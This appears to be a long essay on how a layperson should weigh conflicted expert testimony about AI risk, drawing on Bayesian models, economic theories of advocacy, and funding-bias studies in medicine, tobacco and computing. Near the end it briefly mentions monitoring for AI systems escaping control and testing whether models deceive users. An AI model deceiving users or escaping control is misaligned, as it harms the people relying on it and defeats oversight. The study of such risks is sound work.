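Several psychologists have compared people's reactions to ad hominem arguments with what Bayes's rule prescribes. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, use a model in which an unreliable speaker is equally likely to argue for or against a claim, whether or not it is true. In one example, a woman recommends investing in her own company. A listener with no prior opinion who thinks she is reliable becomes 99.5 percent confident that investing is a good idea. He then hears that she is a sociopath and halves his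 estimate of the chance that she is reliable, and his confidence falls to 75 percent.

In their other example, a doctor who smokes advises a patient to quit. His advice raises her confidence that quitting would be good for her from 80 percent to 99.9 percent. If she then learns that he smokes and decides he is only half as likely to be reliable, her confidence drops to 92 percent. An attack on the speaker therefore has the most effect on listeners who know least about the subject. A speaker's perceived reliability also limits how far his word can move a listener. If she starts undecided and thinks he has a 60 percent chance of being reliable, nothing he tells her can raise her confidence above 80 percent.

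Oaksford and Hahn gave 32 psychology students short dialogues in which one character has heard somebody support a claim and a friend attacks that person. In one dialogue, a woman recommends a contracting company that her father-in-law owns. The students rated how convinced the first character should be before and after learning about the family connection. The average rating fell from 68 percent to 51 percent when the character had strongly believed that the recommendation was good, and from 54 percent to 35 percent when the character had merely thought it possible.

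The model fitted the results well, but the experiment can't show whether the students mistook a motive for evidence of falsehood. The experimenters used the model to infer the characters' beliefs before the recommendation instead of asking about them. A fall to 35 percent could therefore mean that students had only stopped trusting the woman, or that they now took her stake as evidence that the contractor was bad. The friend in the dialogue also says the recommendation is wrong, which may have lowered the ratings by itself.

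Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, tested an extreme form of personal attack, the argument that something must be bad because Hitler did it. On a Bayesian view, this is evidence only to the extent that Hitler did bad things more often than good ones. The researchers calculated how convincing the argument should be, using the participants' own probabilities in two experiments and frequencies supplied to the participants in a third. The participants' ratings closely matched the calculations. This shows that people reason consistently from their assumptions about a person, but the assumptions may be wrong. Someone who greatly overestimates how often safety researchers raise false alarms could also give ratings that match the calculations.

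Other theorists think that an ad hominem that breaks the rules of fair discussion should not change anyone's mind. Frans van Eemeren and his colleagues found that people do rate such attacks as unreasonable, especially in scientific discussions. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, repeated their study but measured how much people's beliefs changed. The changes depended on how relevant the attack was to whether the claim was true, which the rules of discussion could not explain. The two findings are compatible, since a listener can think a remark unfair and still believe the speaker less because of it.

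### Where a novice could get the numbers

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that a novice has no basis for choosing the figures. She doesn't know whether a safety researcher would warn about an imaginary danger 30, 60 or 90 percent of the time. She could choose numbers that lead to the conclusion she wanted and think she had calculated it. Levy's argument that it takes expertise to judge how far incentives distort a debate applies to these probabilities.

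Past frequencies might supply some of the probabilities a novice needs. In the cancer-drug research that Goldman mentions, 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. But she would have to know how often each group reached an unfavourable conclusion when the drug was bad and how often when it was good, and she can't work that out from the overall percentages. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophe.

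She doesn't need exact figures if, like Goldman's novice, she only wants to rank the experts. If two experts are equally likely to warn about a real danger, but one is more likely than the other to warn about an imaginary one, his warning counts for less whatever the exact numbers are. A range is often as useful as a single figure. Suppose the paid expert's chance of warning about an imaginary danger is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. His warning then raises her estimate of the danger from 20 percent to between 21 and 37 percent, which is less than the 50 percent she would reach after a warning from the disinterested expert.

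A novice can be more confident in discounting what she expected an interested expert to say than in giving extra weight to testimony against interest. Over the same range, the paid expert's reassurance takes her estimate to anywhere from 2 to 11 percent, while the disinterested expert's takes it to 6 percent, so she can't tell which deserves more weight.

Her starting belief may be as doubtful as the other figures, but the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on it. The paid expert's warning multiplies anyone's odds by about 1.6, which moves one listener from 1 percent to 1.6 percent and another from 50 percent to 61 percent. The two may disagree about the danger as much as before and still agree on how strong the warning is as evidence.

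Ranking experts by their interests also assumes that they are equally well informed. Suppose an AI company's researcher stands to gain from alarm but sees the company's unpublished tests, so he would warn 98 percent of the time if the danger were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. An outsider with no stake who sees only the published reports would warn 60 percent and 40 percent of the time. The researcher's warning raises the novice's probability that the danger is real from 20 percent to 45 percent, while the outsider's raises it only to 27 percent. Goldman's rule applies only when the novice has no other reason to trust one expert over the other, and access to the systems is such a reason.

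## Whether opposed interests cancel out

According to the symmetric-motive argument, laypeople should ignore stakes because every side has one. To test this advice, suppose the novice who went from 20 to 28 percent after a paid warning next listens to someone whose pay depends on the opposite message. He is the warner's mirror image, reassuring her with probability 0.95 if there is no danger and 0.6 if there is. His reassurance multiplies her odds of danger by 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, which exactly undoes the warning's factor of 1.58 and returns her to 20 percent.

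A quarrel like this should not change a listener's estimate of the danger, whether that estimate was 1 percent or 60 percent, because the probability of a warning from one expert and a reassurance from the other is 0.57 whether or not the danger is real. Listeners often change their estimates anyway. Some put the chance at 50 percent because the experts disagree, and others decide that there is no danger because both experts have a financial motive.

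In this case the symmetric-motive argument gives the right answer. If the novice treated both speakers as disinterested, she would multiply her odds by 4, divide them by 4, and also finish at 20 percent. But suppose the reassurer is more heavily captured, and reassures her with probability 0.98 if there is no danger and 0.9 if there is. His reassurance is then very weak evidence, and she should finish at about 27 percent. If she ignored the stakes, she would still finish at 20 percent. Both speakers have a stake in both cases, but the stakes cancel out only if they distort the two speakers' statements equally.

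Opposed speakers are most useful when they agree, and a novice who ignored stakes would also miss those occasions. The mirror-image reassurer admits a real danger 40 percent of the time and raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time. If he and the paid warner independently warn her, her belief should rise from 20 to 76 percent. Two paid warners would raise it only to 39 percent. She can't tell these cases apart unless she knows which conclusion each speaker's stake favors.

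### Rivals who can hide evidence but not fake it

The hope that rival interests will bring out the truth is much older than the AI dispute. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica write that it has inspired policies such as freedom of the press and trials between opposing parties. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when the hope is justified, using a model in which parties can hide evidence but can't fake it. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes a seller who can prove that his product meets one standard without mentioning a stricter one that it fails.

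A buyer who knows about both standards, and understands why sellers keep quiet, will infer that a product fails the standard its seller doesn't mention, even if no rival tells her. A buyer who has never heard of the stricter standard learns only what somebody shows her. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally solve this problem, though it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of the condition, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Two sellers whose products both fail the strict standard have no reason to mention it, however fiercely they compete.

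Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, studied an even less promising listener, a jury that treats hand-picked evidence as a random sample. Botelho explains their model with coin flips, where the coin's chance of landing heads represents how far the defendant is liable. Each side pays for its own flips, and the plaintiff shows the jury only heads while the defendant shows only tails. Suppose the coin lands heads 80 percent of the time and each side flips it 50 times. The plaintiff shows 40 heads and the defendant shows 10 tails, so the jury arrives at the right figure of 80 percent. This happens because the side the facts favour finds favourable evidence more easily.

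Froeb and Kobayashi found that a jury reaches the right answer even if it starts with a prejudice, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. But this result depends on how the prejudice enters the jury's estimate. Botelho reports that when Farmer and Pecorino had the prejudice multiply the evidence instead of being added to it, the rival evidence no longer removed the prejudice, and in some circumstances made it worse.

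### Paying people to look for one side's evidence

Advocates may also find more evidence than a neutral investigator would. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued this in 1999, and Beniers, Dur and Swank explained the mechanism in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003). Someone who commissions research often can't check how hard the researcher looked, so she ties his pay to the decision that follows. Suppose a foundation asks one researcher for reasons to restrict an AI system and reasons to promote it, and pays him a bonus if it does either. Once he finds a strong reason to restrict it, he stops looking, because if he found an equally strong reason to promote it, the foundation would do nothing and he would lose his bonus. If the foundation instead hires two researchers, one for each side, both have reason to keep looking.

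Beniers and colleagues found a weakness in this arrangement. Once one researcher has found something, the most the other can achieve is to return the decision to doing nothing, so he will stop searching unless he is also paid for that outcome. AI companies already have a motive to keep searching, because a rebuttal is worth money to them even if it only prevents a new rule. But the researchers in both models have to hand over whatever they find. A company or campaign group that can keep its results private may gather a lot of evidence and leave the public no better informed.

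Theorists disagree about whether hearing opposed advocates leads to better decisions than relying on a neutral inquirer. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) finds that an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties does better than one who investigates alone, even if she would have been as well informed as they are on average, because she can decide which party carries the burden of proof. But Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) finds that neither arrangement is always better. The parties know more than a neutral inquirer, but in the model the court hears only each side's most favourable evidence and decides by the difference between the two, whereas the inquirer averages everything she collects. Someone who follows a dispute through the news is closer to the court's position, because the most alarming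 and the most reassuring findings spread most widely.

### Rivals who can say anything

Much of what people say about AI risk is opinion that a listener can't check. Krishna and Morgan (1999) studied advice of this kind in *A Model of Expertise*. Applied to AI, their model has a minister who must choose how strictly to regulate it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level depends on facts that her advisers know and she doesn't, and she regards every level as equally likely to be right. Each adviser wants a level somewhat above or below the right one. They speak in turn, in public, and everyone knows which way each leans and how far.

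Suppose an adviser wants rules 0.025 stricter than they should be. The minister can't rely on an exact figure from him, because he would inflate it. Krishna and Morgan calculate that the most she can learn is which of four ranges contains the right level, with divisions at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. From an adviser who wants rules about 0.11 too strict, she can learn only whether the right level is above or below about 0.28.

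If the two advisers didn't know about each other, the minister could combine their answers and do slightly better than with either alone. But each knows that the other is also advising her, so the more biased adviser adds nothing. In the best arrangement that uses both, her average loss, measured by the square of her error, is about three times what it would be if she listened only to the less biased one.

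Advisers who lean in opposite directions help. Suppose the right level is 0.5, the first adviser wants it lower, and the second wants it 0.1 too high. The minister announces that she will follow the first adviser unless the second names a figure at least 0.2 higher. If the first understates the level as 0.4, the second can reply with 0.6, exactly what he wants, and the first ends up with stricter rules than if he had told the truth. If the first says 0.5, the second would have to name 0.7 to overrule him and would gain nothing, so the first tells the truth. The method fails when the right level is above 0.8, because no figure on the scale is then 0.2 higher. *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version of the paper, adds that a longer debate with rebuttals may reveal the right level in every case.

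The minister learns nothing from two opposed advisers, separately or together, if both are extremists. Krishna and Morgan use "extremist" to mean someone who would push for one end of the scale whatever the facts were.

All of this assumes a single scale. In 2002 the economist Marco Battaglini showed that a question with several dimensions can be easier for the listener. Suppose the minister must decide how strictly to test AI systems and how much to spend on public research. One adviser wants looser tests but gains nothing by misleading her about research, and the other wants more research money but doesn't care about tests. She can ask each about the subject in which he has no stake. Battaglini found that a listener can usually learn everything two advisers know in roughly this way, even if their biases are very strong, provided that the biases don't lie along the same line.

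### How far the AI dispute meets the conditions

The most optimistic models assume that a listener can check the evidence. That holds for some evidence about AI, such as a published, repeatable test of a released system, but not for a company's results on an unreleased system or a forecast about the end of the decade. When the evidence can't be checked, the novice is in the position of Krishna and Morgan's minister, with the added difficulty that her advisers don't know the truth either.

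A novice may also be listening to extremists, though strong demands don't prove it. Yudkowsky has called for a shutdown of all the large computing centres that train the most powerful AI, and Andreessen opposes most restraints. Both say that the facts justify their positions. In the economists' sense, Yudkowsky would be an extremist only if he still wanted the shutdown after learning that the danger was small, and Andreessen only if he still opposed restraints after learning that it was large. The novice can't test this directly, but she can ask each of them what evidence would change his mind.

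Unequal resources would mislead even Froeb and Kobayashi's jury. If the defendant could afford 200 flips of the same coin and the plaintiff only 50, the jury would see 40 heads and 40 tails and conclude that the coin was fair. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) describes a main drawback of trials between opposing parties: each side's private wealth limits how much it can investigate. AI companies have far more money than safety nonprofits, which in turn have far more than most academic critics. A novice who gives each side's best evidence equal weight will therefore tend to overrate the side that could afford the longest search.

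Access to unreleased models is also unequal, but some people who warn and some who reassure have it. Coxon and Hubinger saw their companies' systems from the inside, as did less worried colleagues. The people without access are mostly outside the companies, including academic critics, many of the nonprofits' researchers and nearly all the accelerationists who only invest.

Shin's point about the burden of proof suggests how to use this difference. Suppose a company would publish a convincing reassuring result 70 percent of the time if its system were safe, and never if it were dangerous. If it publishes nothing, a novice who put the chance of danger at 20 percent should raise it to 45. Suppose also that an outside critic, who can't examine the system, would have convincing proof of danger only 10 percent of the time even if it were dangerous. If he produces none, she should lower her estimate,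 but only to 43. The two silences don't cancel, because the company was much better placed to produce evidence. These figures assume that the company would publish every good result, but it might withhold some to keep its methods secret. The public also can't summon and cross-examine the company, as a court could.

### A claim that both sides gain from

The biases of opposed camps can cancel only on points where their interests are opposed. A company that warns of catastrophe and a company that promises abundance disagree about how AI will turn out, but both gain if investors think it will be extremely powerful, so their biases on that question don't cancel.

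A lean that both sides share can have a large effect. Suppose the novice thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI will soon become extremely powerful, and a 50 percent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 20 percent. She hears a warner and a promiser whose claims about catastrophe cancel exactly, so she keeps her 50 percent estimate. But both also tell her that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and each would say so with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.6 if it were not. If they judged independently, her belief that AI will be powerful should rise from 40 to 63 percent, and her estimate of the overall risk from 20 to 31 percent.

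She would make a much larger error if she assumed that bitter opponents must be right about anything they agree on. If she treated both speakers as disinterested about whether AI will be powerful, and gave each one's statement a likelihood ratio of 4, she would become 91 percent sure that it will be and put the risk of catastrophe at 46 percent. But if both would have called AI powerful whatever the evidence, her estimate of the risk should have stayed at 20 percent.

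The two camps may not have reached their views independently either. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, published in 2024, Émile Torres traces both to the same circles. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Hassabis then asked Peter Thiel, another founder of the conference, for money and received $1.85 million. Tallinn invested the next year. Altman later wrote, partly in jest, that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in building advanced AI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

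This history is good evidence that the people who warn about AI and the people who build it did not independently come to believe that machines as capable as humans are possible and may be close. It is not evidence that the belief is false, since a group of friends can be right. Torres also concludes that governments should stop listening to the movements behind the warnings, and calls those movements the greatest underlying danger. But a common origin is only a reason for governments to give less weight to the agreement between the two groups, not to ignore arguments that others can check.

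A novice trying to find out whether AI is likely to become extremely powerful would learn more from speakers who stand to lose if it does. LeCun's start-up is a bet that today's language models are a dead end, so if he conceded that they were approaching human abilities, that would tell her more than another forecast from OpenAI or Anthropic. For the same reason, his denials should count for less. Academic critics who have built their reputations on the claim that AI is overrated are in a similar position. LeCun and these critics come close to meeting the condition that someone should want the truth known, whatever it turns out to be, but they rarely see the unreleased systems that would best support or refute their claims.

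### Five warners with one source

People who cannot judge an argument themselves often count the experts on each side. The count can mislead because, as Goldman showed with his likelihood ratio, an expert who would repeat another's opinion whether or not it was true adds no evidence for that opinion.

Suppose five people give the same paid warning. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the five count as one warning, and the novice's probability should be 28 percent. If all five judged independently, she should multiply her odds by 1.58 five times, which brings her to 71 percent. A novice who wrongly assumes independence will be about two and a half times as confident as she should be.

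Most groups fall somewhere between these two cases. If each of the four later speakers has an even chance of repeating the first and otherwise makes up his own mind, she should reach about 47 percent.

A minority can also outweigh a majority whose members depend on each other. Suppose five warners all repeat one source, while two mirror-image reassurers reached their conclusions independently. Counting each expert separately would leave the novice at about 50 percent, but she should be at 14 percent. Goldman argues that a novice who knew how creationists and evolutionary biologists form their beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists, even if there were more of them.

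An expert who relies on another can still add evidence. Goldman describes two ways this may happen. The second expert may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as an experiment of his own. Or he may have started from the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed, and found answers to them. Either way, his agreement counts because he might have rejected the claim if it had been false, even though the first expert accepted it. A researcher who reads Hubinger's post and reposts it approvingly has probably done neither. But one who tested a model herself and was alarmed by the results has added evidence, even if Hubinger's warning prompted her test.

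The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener with no evidence either way could assume that experts' opinions are independent. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person. The AI dispute supports his view. Safety researchers have read many of the same books and essays, and colleagues at one company see the same internal results and hold the same shares. Accelerationists quote one another too, and several critics of safety funding rely on Weiss-Blatt's research, though repeating her figures doesn't make them more reliable.

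### Coady's defence of counting

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that it is often a bad idea to go by the number of experts on each side, but rejects Goldman's general reason, which he calls the non-independence principle. It holds that people whose opinions depend wholly on one another's should count only once. Coady argues that the principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that his examples of a guru's disciples and people who spread rumours are unconvincing.

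The principle could fail when a follower chooses carefully whom to follow. Suppose a scientist the novice has never heard of warns her about a danger. She thinks he is equally likely to be a good judge, who warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, or a useless one, who warns half the time regardless. His warning raises her estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 20 to 32 percent. Then a colleague who has watched him work for years, but has never looked into this danger, repeats his warning. If the colleague would repeat a good judge's warning 90 percent of the time and a useless one's 30 percent of the time, her agreement should raise the novice's estimate to 40 percent.

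Goldman's formula gives the same answer. The colleague will repeat a true warning more often than a false one, because the scientists she trusts are more often right. That she only repeats him doesn't mean she is as likely to repeat him when he is wrong as when he is right. A follower's agreement can be evidence of whether the leader is right, even if the follower has no independent knowledge of the question.

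How much weight a scientist's followers add to his view depends on why they follow him. A researcher who defers to Hinton after decades of seeing which of his ideas worked provides evidence about his judgement. Someone who began to admire him only when he started warning about AI provides almost none, because she would have admired any eminent scientist who said the same. This second kind of follower is common wherever people join a camp because they already share its views, and it includes accelerationists who discovered LeCun through his attacks on the warnings.

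Coady thinks Goldman's principle points towards an important truth, and he uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it. A cascade begins when people see what others decided before them and sensibly follow, disregarding their own evidence. Suppose people must say in turn whether a system is dangerous, and each has private evidence that is right two times in three. If the first two say it is dangerous, the third should agree even if her own evidence suggests it is safe, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everybody after her is in the same position. The first two will both be wrong one time in nine, and then a thousand people may agree on a mistake although two thirds of them had evidence against it.

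Everyone in the cascade may be honest, competent and free of any stake, but their number is still misleading because only the first two statements contained new information. Coady ends with a qualified defence of counting experts. The cascade suggests one qualification, that experts who gave their opinions before hearing anyone else's should count for more than experts who joined an agreement that was already public.

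The open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed is hard to weigh. Some signatories had probably seen unpublished test results and would have refused to sign if the results had reassured them. Others may have signed because colleagues they respected had, which is weaker evidence, though on Coady's side of the argument it can still count. Many also share an employer, and so a financial stake in people thinking AI is powerful. A novice who doesn't know how many signatories were of each kind should give the letter more weight than one employee's warning but far less than 1,300 separate warnings.

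## Funding and findings in medicine, tobacco and computer science

Most of the evidence on how often money changes what experts conclude comes from medicine. Reports of clinical trials usually declare who paid for them, so researchers can gather the studies of one kind of drug, sort them by funder and count how many in each group favour the product. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that hundreds of studies of industry influence have been published since the mid-1990s.

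### Drug companies and nonprofits

Goldman's figures for cancer drugs come from one of the earlier counts, by Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which weigh a drug's cost against its benefits. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38 percent of the analyses funded by nonprofits and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The gap looks smaller if we compare favourable or neutral conclusions, which made up 62 percent for nonprofits and 95 percent for companies, a ratio of about 1.5. A later study by the same group covered everything published on the economics of six new cancer drugs. It found that the two kinds of sponsor also reported their data differently, which may explain part of the original gap.

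Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, reviewed 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer sponsored them (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If half of all independent studies favour a product, that ratio implies that 67 percent of company-sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results, as distinct from the conclusions drawn from them. Only four papers covered harmful side effects, and the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report harms much less often than others or much more often.

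Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). In the review itself, she and her colleagues graded the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Bero, who doesn't count beliefs as conflicts of interest, has published on industry influence since at least 1998, so she has a reputation to defend on this question.

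The pattern is not universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found a link with positive results and six did not. Only two of the 11 searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link.

The gap may also arise because companies back better products. Suppose companies pay only for trials of drugs that did well in earlier tests, so that 80 percent of the drugs they test work, compared with half of those that public bodies test. If every trial gave the right answer, company trials would be favourable 1.6 times as often as public ones, a larger ratio than Cochrane's, even without any bias.

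*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Who pays for a trial doesn't change how well the drugs work, yet a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer was the sponsor. Differences in the trials' length, doses and patients explained little of this gap. ScienceBlog gives the example of two antidepressants, Effexor and Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. A split this lopsided would occur about one time in eight even if the funder made no difference, so Oostrom's conclusion depends on all her pairs taken together.

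### Passive smoking and soft drinks

The largest difference on record comes from tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful. After controlling for quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that only the authors' affiliation predicted a review's conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

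The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that industry-affiliated reviews were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but this misreads an odds ratio. As a probability approaches 100 percent, the odds grow much faster than the probability does. At least 13 percent of the reviews by unaffiliated authors found no harm (10 of at most 77), so reviews by affiliated authors were at most about eight times as likely to do so, even if every one of them did. That is still a very large difference, and the BMJ also reported that three quarters of the reviews failed to disclose their funding.

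The link between funding and findings is stronger in studies of drinks than in medicine, but weaker than in tobacco research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the study. None of the 16 experiments funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19. Cochrane's ratio for medicine converts to an odds ratio of about 2 if half of independent studies are favourable.

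These differences probably depend on how far the truth is from what the sponsor would like. A company with a good drug can often get a favourable result honestly, but a tobacco company could not honestly get a finding that smoke was harmless. Passive smoking does harm people, so it is clear which reviewers were wrong. A novice doesn't know whether AI companies are more like the maker of a good drug or a cigarette maker, which is what she was trying to find out.

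### How money works without lies

A sponsor can shape the evidence without publishing anything false, for example by choosing which questions get studied. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how American tobacco companies set up a research council that claimed by 1986 to have spent more than $130 million on independent science. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and some went to research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The council's lawyers would not fund proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. The comparisons above cannot detect this kind of influence because they only compare studies of the same question.

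In a drug trial, the sponsor also chooses the comparator, the treatment that the other patients receive. Suppose a company tests its painkiller against half the usual dose of a rival's. Its own pill does better and the report is accurate, but doctors still don't know which one to prescribe. Cochrane's reviewers used standard checks, such as whether patients were assigned at random and whether anyone could tell who was getting which drug. Company-sponsored trials did better than the others on concealing who got which drug, and as well on most of the other checks. The reviewers concluded that the extra favourable results came from something the checks miss. Unfair comparators could be part of it, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Oostrom found a gap even between trials that compared the same two drugs, after allowing for dosage.

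The evidence is more direct for unpublished results. According to the James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests in medicine, Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial plans, submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s, with the reports that followed. Whether the researchers reported an outcome depended on whether it was statistically significant, though they denied suppressing anything. Oostrom also found that publication bias, the tendency to publish some results and not others, was an important part of the gap she measured. The effect can be large. If two drugs were equally good, a company that ran 24 trials comparing them should expect its own to win about 12. If it published all the wins and only two of the losses, its drug would have won 12 of 14 published trials, the same record as Effexor's. Oostrom thinks that pre-registration, which means publicly announcing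 a trial before it starts, may prevent this, because outsiders can then see which results never appeared.

Company-sponsored studies can also help a product by wording their conclusions favourably. Cochrane's reviewers found that conclusions matched results only 0.83 times as often in company-sponsored studies as in other studies. If they match in 90 percent of independent studies, for example, they match in about 75 percent of company-sponsored ones. Only six papers measured this, and the confidence interval reaches 0.98, so the true difference could be tiny. A novice can sometimes check for a mismatch by reading a study's results as well as its summary.

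A sponsor can also fund researchers who already agree with it, a practice that philosophers of science call industrial selection. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, stress that it works even when the scientists are honest. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers use a method that seldom finds harm from a product, and each publishes one paper a year. If company grants let those 20 publish three each, their share of the literature rises from 20 to 43 percent, although nobody has changed their mind or written anything they don't believe.

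Studies that compare conclusions by funder can't separate the effect of funders choosing people who already agree with them from the effect of pressure on the people they fund. Only randomly assigning people to funders could do that. Selection also limits what a novice can learn from a speaker's old statements. For example, investors may have chosen the Mechanize founder because he already doubted AI risk, and a foundation may have given a safety researcher a grant because she had long been worried about it.

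### Counting company ties in computing

Research on computing has mostly counted researchers' ties to companies, without comparing the conclusions of those who have ties and those who don't. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among the 33 who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI, 19 had received such funding, and 32 had ties to these companies when jobs, internships and support during graduate study were also counted.

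The last number covers any tie at any point in a career, and the funding of 16 other ethics researchers was unknown. The companies don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers. Among all AI researchers with known funding at the four universities, 48 of 83 (58 percent) had direct grants or awards, the same share as among ethics researchers.

Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco as a comparison partly to make use of readers' gut reaction against it, because academics who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway research. The comparison may help readers understand the argument, but their disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about Google. Abdalla and Abdalla also don't claim that technology companies intend to distort research. The tobacco companies' intentions became clear only when lawsuits exposed their internal documents.

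Estimates of company involvement in AI research depend on whether researchers count affiliations or funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and found that about 28 percent had at least one author affiliated with a company. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that 10 percent of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged company funding. Twelve percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. The difference may reflect better computers and data as much as influence. Either way, a novice is more likely to come across research that companies paid for.

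In the most detailed study of undisclosed ties, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for any author who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period. They found ties on 49 percent of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20 percent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie. Of the papers handled by an academic editor, more than a third had an editor with recent company ties, which none of the published papers mentioned.

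They estimate that only about one paper in five had no company ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. That figure is less certain than the others, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties about as often as the 82 who agreed to be named. The definition of a tie is also broad, since writing a paper with a Google employee counts even if no money changed hands. But public records miss many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that published sources had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which the editors had company funding. They have not released their data, because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't check the count. Two of the four researchers disclose minor ties of their own, including a $50,000 Meta grant on which one was senior personnel, though he received no money from it.

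Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share false headlines and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This fits the worry that companies steer attention from their products to their users. It would also happen if companies funded people already studying users, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the ties or the choice of topic came first. They did not compare findings within a topic.

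The 2025 article gives one example of differing standards of proof. When Meta's researchers measured whether Facebook improved well-being, they used a lenient threshold, counting a result as significant if the probability of getting it by chance was below 0.1. Meta also worked with outside academics on a study of the 2020 American election, in which leaving the platform seemed to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The probability of getting that result by chance was 0.015, but a correction for testing many outcomes at once raised it to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. It would have counted under the lenient threshold. Such corrections are good practice, so the fault may lie with the well-being study, and two studies can't show how often standards differ in this way.

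### AI safety research and its donors

No study seems to have compared the findings of AI safety research by philanthropic funder. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an institution that would watch public sources for signs of AI systems escaping control. It notes that philanthropists who support AI safety hold particular assumptions about the risk, which could affect what the institution monitored and how it presented its findings. It still recommends them as the main source of about $50 million in funding, because money from the companies under observation would be worse. In the interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several experts doubted the neutrality of research by AI companies, and one suspected the safety community of prejudice against academic work. Nobody has measured whether either suspicion is right.

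The medical method would not be easy to apply to AI safety. Friedberg and Cochrane could use studies without company money as a rough standard because most funders of those studies had no reason to want a drug to fail. Many AI safety nonprofits, however, depend on donors who already think the danger is grave. If the nonprofits' papers reported more danger than the companies' papers did, the companies could be hiding it, the nonprofits could be exaggerating it, or both. Government-funded work might be a better standard, though a government that wants to lead the world in AI also has a stake in the findings.

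Oostrom's design could still help with part of the problem, because companies, nonprofits and government institutes sometimes test the same model. A researcher could compare how often each reports that the model deceived its users. If they disagreed, another laboratory could repeat the tests to find out whose result was closer. But nobody can check Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent this way, because there is no trial to repeat and no outcome yet to compare it with.

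## Experiments on paid experts and on listeners told of a conflict

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned each expert to work for one side. In the studies of research funding, researchers could not be randomly assigned to funders.

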